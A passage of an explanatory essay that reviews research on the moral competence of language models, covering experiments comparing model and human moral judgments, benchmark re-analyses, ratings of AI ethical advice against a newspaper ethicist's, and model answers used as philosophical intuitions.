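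This is a good answer to all three versions of the objection, but it covers only the reasons the model gives. A reader can reject a bad argument much more easily than she can notice that the model left out the most important consideration. She may also be unable to check some premises, such as how much a fish suffers. Checking also takes discipline. Landes recalls that some advice from GPT-4o was so incisive that he exclaimed "oh" and lost all his uncertainty about the dilemma. He may have seen at once that the advice was right, but very persuasive bad advice could feel the same.

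### Moral performance and moral competence

A person who lacks the time to check every reason would like some assurance that a model responds to the right ones. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Julia Haas and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) addresses this. It distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. UAB Reporter (2026) explains the paper with the help of Joshua May, a co-author who also reviewed the experiments on double effect.

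Linguists use these terms to explain mistakes, but Haas and colleagues worry that a model could give good answers without the competence those answers suggest. They call this the facsimile problem, because a model may reproduce moral reasoning from its training text without doing any.

Haas and colleagues propose testing models on unfamiliar questions and varying one feature at a time. Lying to one's spouse usually becomes acceptable if the lie protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. Suppose two models both change their verdict in 70% of pairs in which a relevant feature changes. If one also changes its verdict in 5% of pairs in which only an irrelevant feature changes, and the other does so in 60%, only the first shows much sign of responding to reasons. They also want each question asked in several formats, since models have given opposite answers to the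 same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form. They add that a test needs to allow for moral differences between cultures, which clever questions can't resolve.

Passing such tests would count against the claim that a model lacks understanding, but it would not show whether the model has moral motivation, because a system could respond to the right features without caring about anyone. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some people reserve "moral competence" for agents with motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and that current models do not have it in this stronger sense. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers looking inside smaller models can trace some causal links, but not yet well enough to confirm that a verdict rests on morally relevant considerations.

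### Language models, laypeople and philosophers

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested several parts of moral competence separately. Six language models and a group of laypeople read short stories and had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why each mattered, reach an overall judgment, and say what else they would need to know. About 590 other people then compared pairs of answers without being told who had written them.

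The first experiment used twelve stories from published research. No model did significantly worse than the laypeople on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. For the second experiment, the team took twelve stories from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded language, and left the relevant features among irrelevant details. The table gives the results for identifying relevant features as the chance that a rater preferred the model's answer to the layperson's.

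| Model | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| GPT-o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

On the new stories, the models explained their reasons and reached conclusions about as well as the laypeople. Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests overestimate models by picking out the relevant features for them. This is plausible, but the second experiment made the relevant features harder to find and also used new stories, which the models could not have memorised. Either change could explain the reversal. The laypeople were also a different group, and for each story the researchers used only the best human answer. GPT-4o had helped rewrite the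 stories, which may have given it an advantage.

All six models are now outdated, and results for later ones look better. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) re-examined a benchmark in which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis of each dilemma should include. Lazar also worked on the two experiments above. Models' analyses covered only about 60 to 75% of the philosophers' points. When asked to write such lists themselves, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84 to 89%. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were narrower than the benchmark's instructions allowed. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' average score from 71% to 89%.

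This shows the original scores were too low, but the list-writing test may be too easy. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81% of the philosophers' points, though its own analyses scored only 54%. Listing what might matter is evidently much easier than building an argument from it. The dilemmas were also carefully curated, so the test doesn't address the difficulty models had with the new stories. Zhu and Lazar say their results don't settle whether models judge for the right reasons.

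### Advice rated against an ethicist's

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Dillion and colleagues, who had earlier compared GPT-3.5's ratings with people's, asked 900 people to rate Appiah's and GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reported, before the study was published in 2025, that people rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The Decoder reports that nuance was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ significantly.

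Some of those columns may have been in GPT-4o's training text. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this by using twenty dilemmas published after the release of GPT-4, the model they tested. They also showed it one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style. Laypeople chose the model's advice 60% of the time and business students 51%. A panel of 17 academics and clergy also rated or compared the advice. Those who compared it chose the model's 56% of the time, but they made too few choices to rule out chance.

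These studies measure how good the advice seems to readers. The psychologist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that a rater who reads quickly may reject an answer that Appiah reached for good reasons after long thought. If most raters share a prejudice, advice that confirms it will score well.

Factors unrelated to correctness also affect ratings. In a second study by Meincke and colleagues, 53% of choices favoured Appiah's advice when labels showed who had written it, and 46% when the same advice was unlabelled. *A moral Turing test* found that people agreed more with justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who had written them. Style probably affects ratings too. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) found that Americans rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of university students,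 and *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025) attributes this to the model's language.

The most surprising result from Kilov and colleagues has the same problem. Raters thought professional philosophers did no better than laypeople on any of the five tasks. Perhaps philosophers have no special skill at everyday dilemmas, or perhaps the raters, who were laypeople themselves, could not recognise it. *Limitations of Computational Morality* observes that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise is possible and that machines can have it. Ratings by the public can't establish either assumption.

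### Artificial intuitions as evidence

Philosophers could use language models without asking them for advice. Experimental philosophers collect people's reactions to imaginary cases, and *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* considers also collecting models' reactions. It defends "non-predictive" research, which doesn't expect models to answer as people would. The models' answers might even be better for philosophical purposes, because people often misunderstand the cases and respond to irrelevant features.

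The paper tests this on free will and determinism, the idea that earlier causes fix everything that happens. People who take determinism to mean that decisions make no difference have misread the story, so philosophers learn little from their answers about the case they intended. The models understood the deterministic stories better than human participants did, but they were highly sensitive to the framing and order of the questions, the kind of irrelevant influence the proposal was meant to avoid. The paper concludes that models are not yet a reliable source of philosophical intuitions.

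Researchers could average a model's answers over many wordings and orders, as Sauter and Schirmer did with moral dilemmas. That would make the answers more stable, but stable answers can still be wrong. They also wouldn't be independent of human opinion. Models learn from text that includes philosophers' arguments about free will, so a model's "intuition" may repeat the view that appears most often in print. If so, collecting many answers from one model would add little to the literature it learned from.

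Better comprehension is still an advantage. If models grasp concepts through use, their answers may be good evidence of what competent speakers mean by "responsible", though this wouldn't settle whether anyone *is* responsible in a deterministic world. A philosopher working towards reflective equilibrium starts from judgments she accepts, and a model's answer isn't one of them until she agrees with it. If she disagrees, she can ask the model for reasons and reread the case to check whether she misread it.
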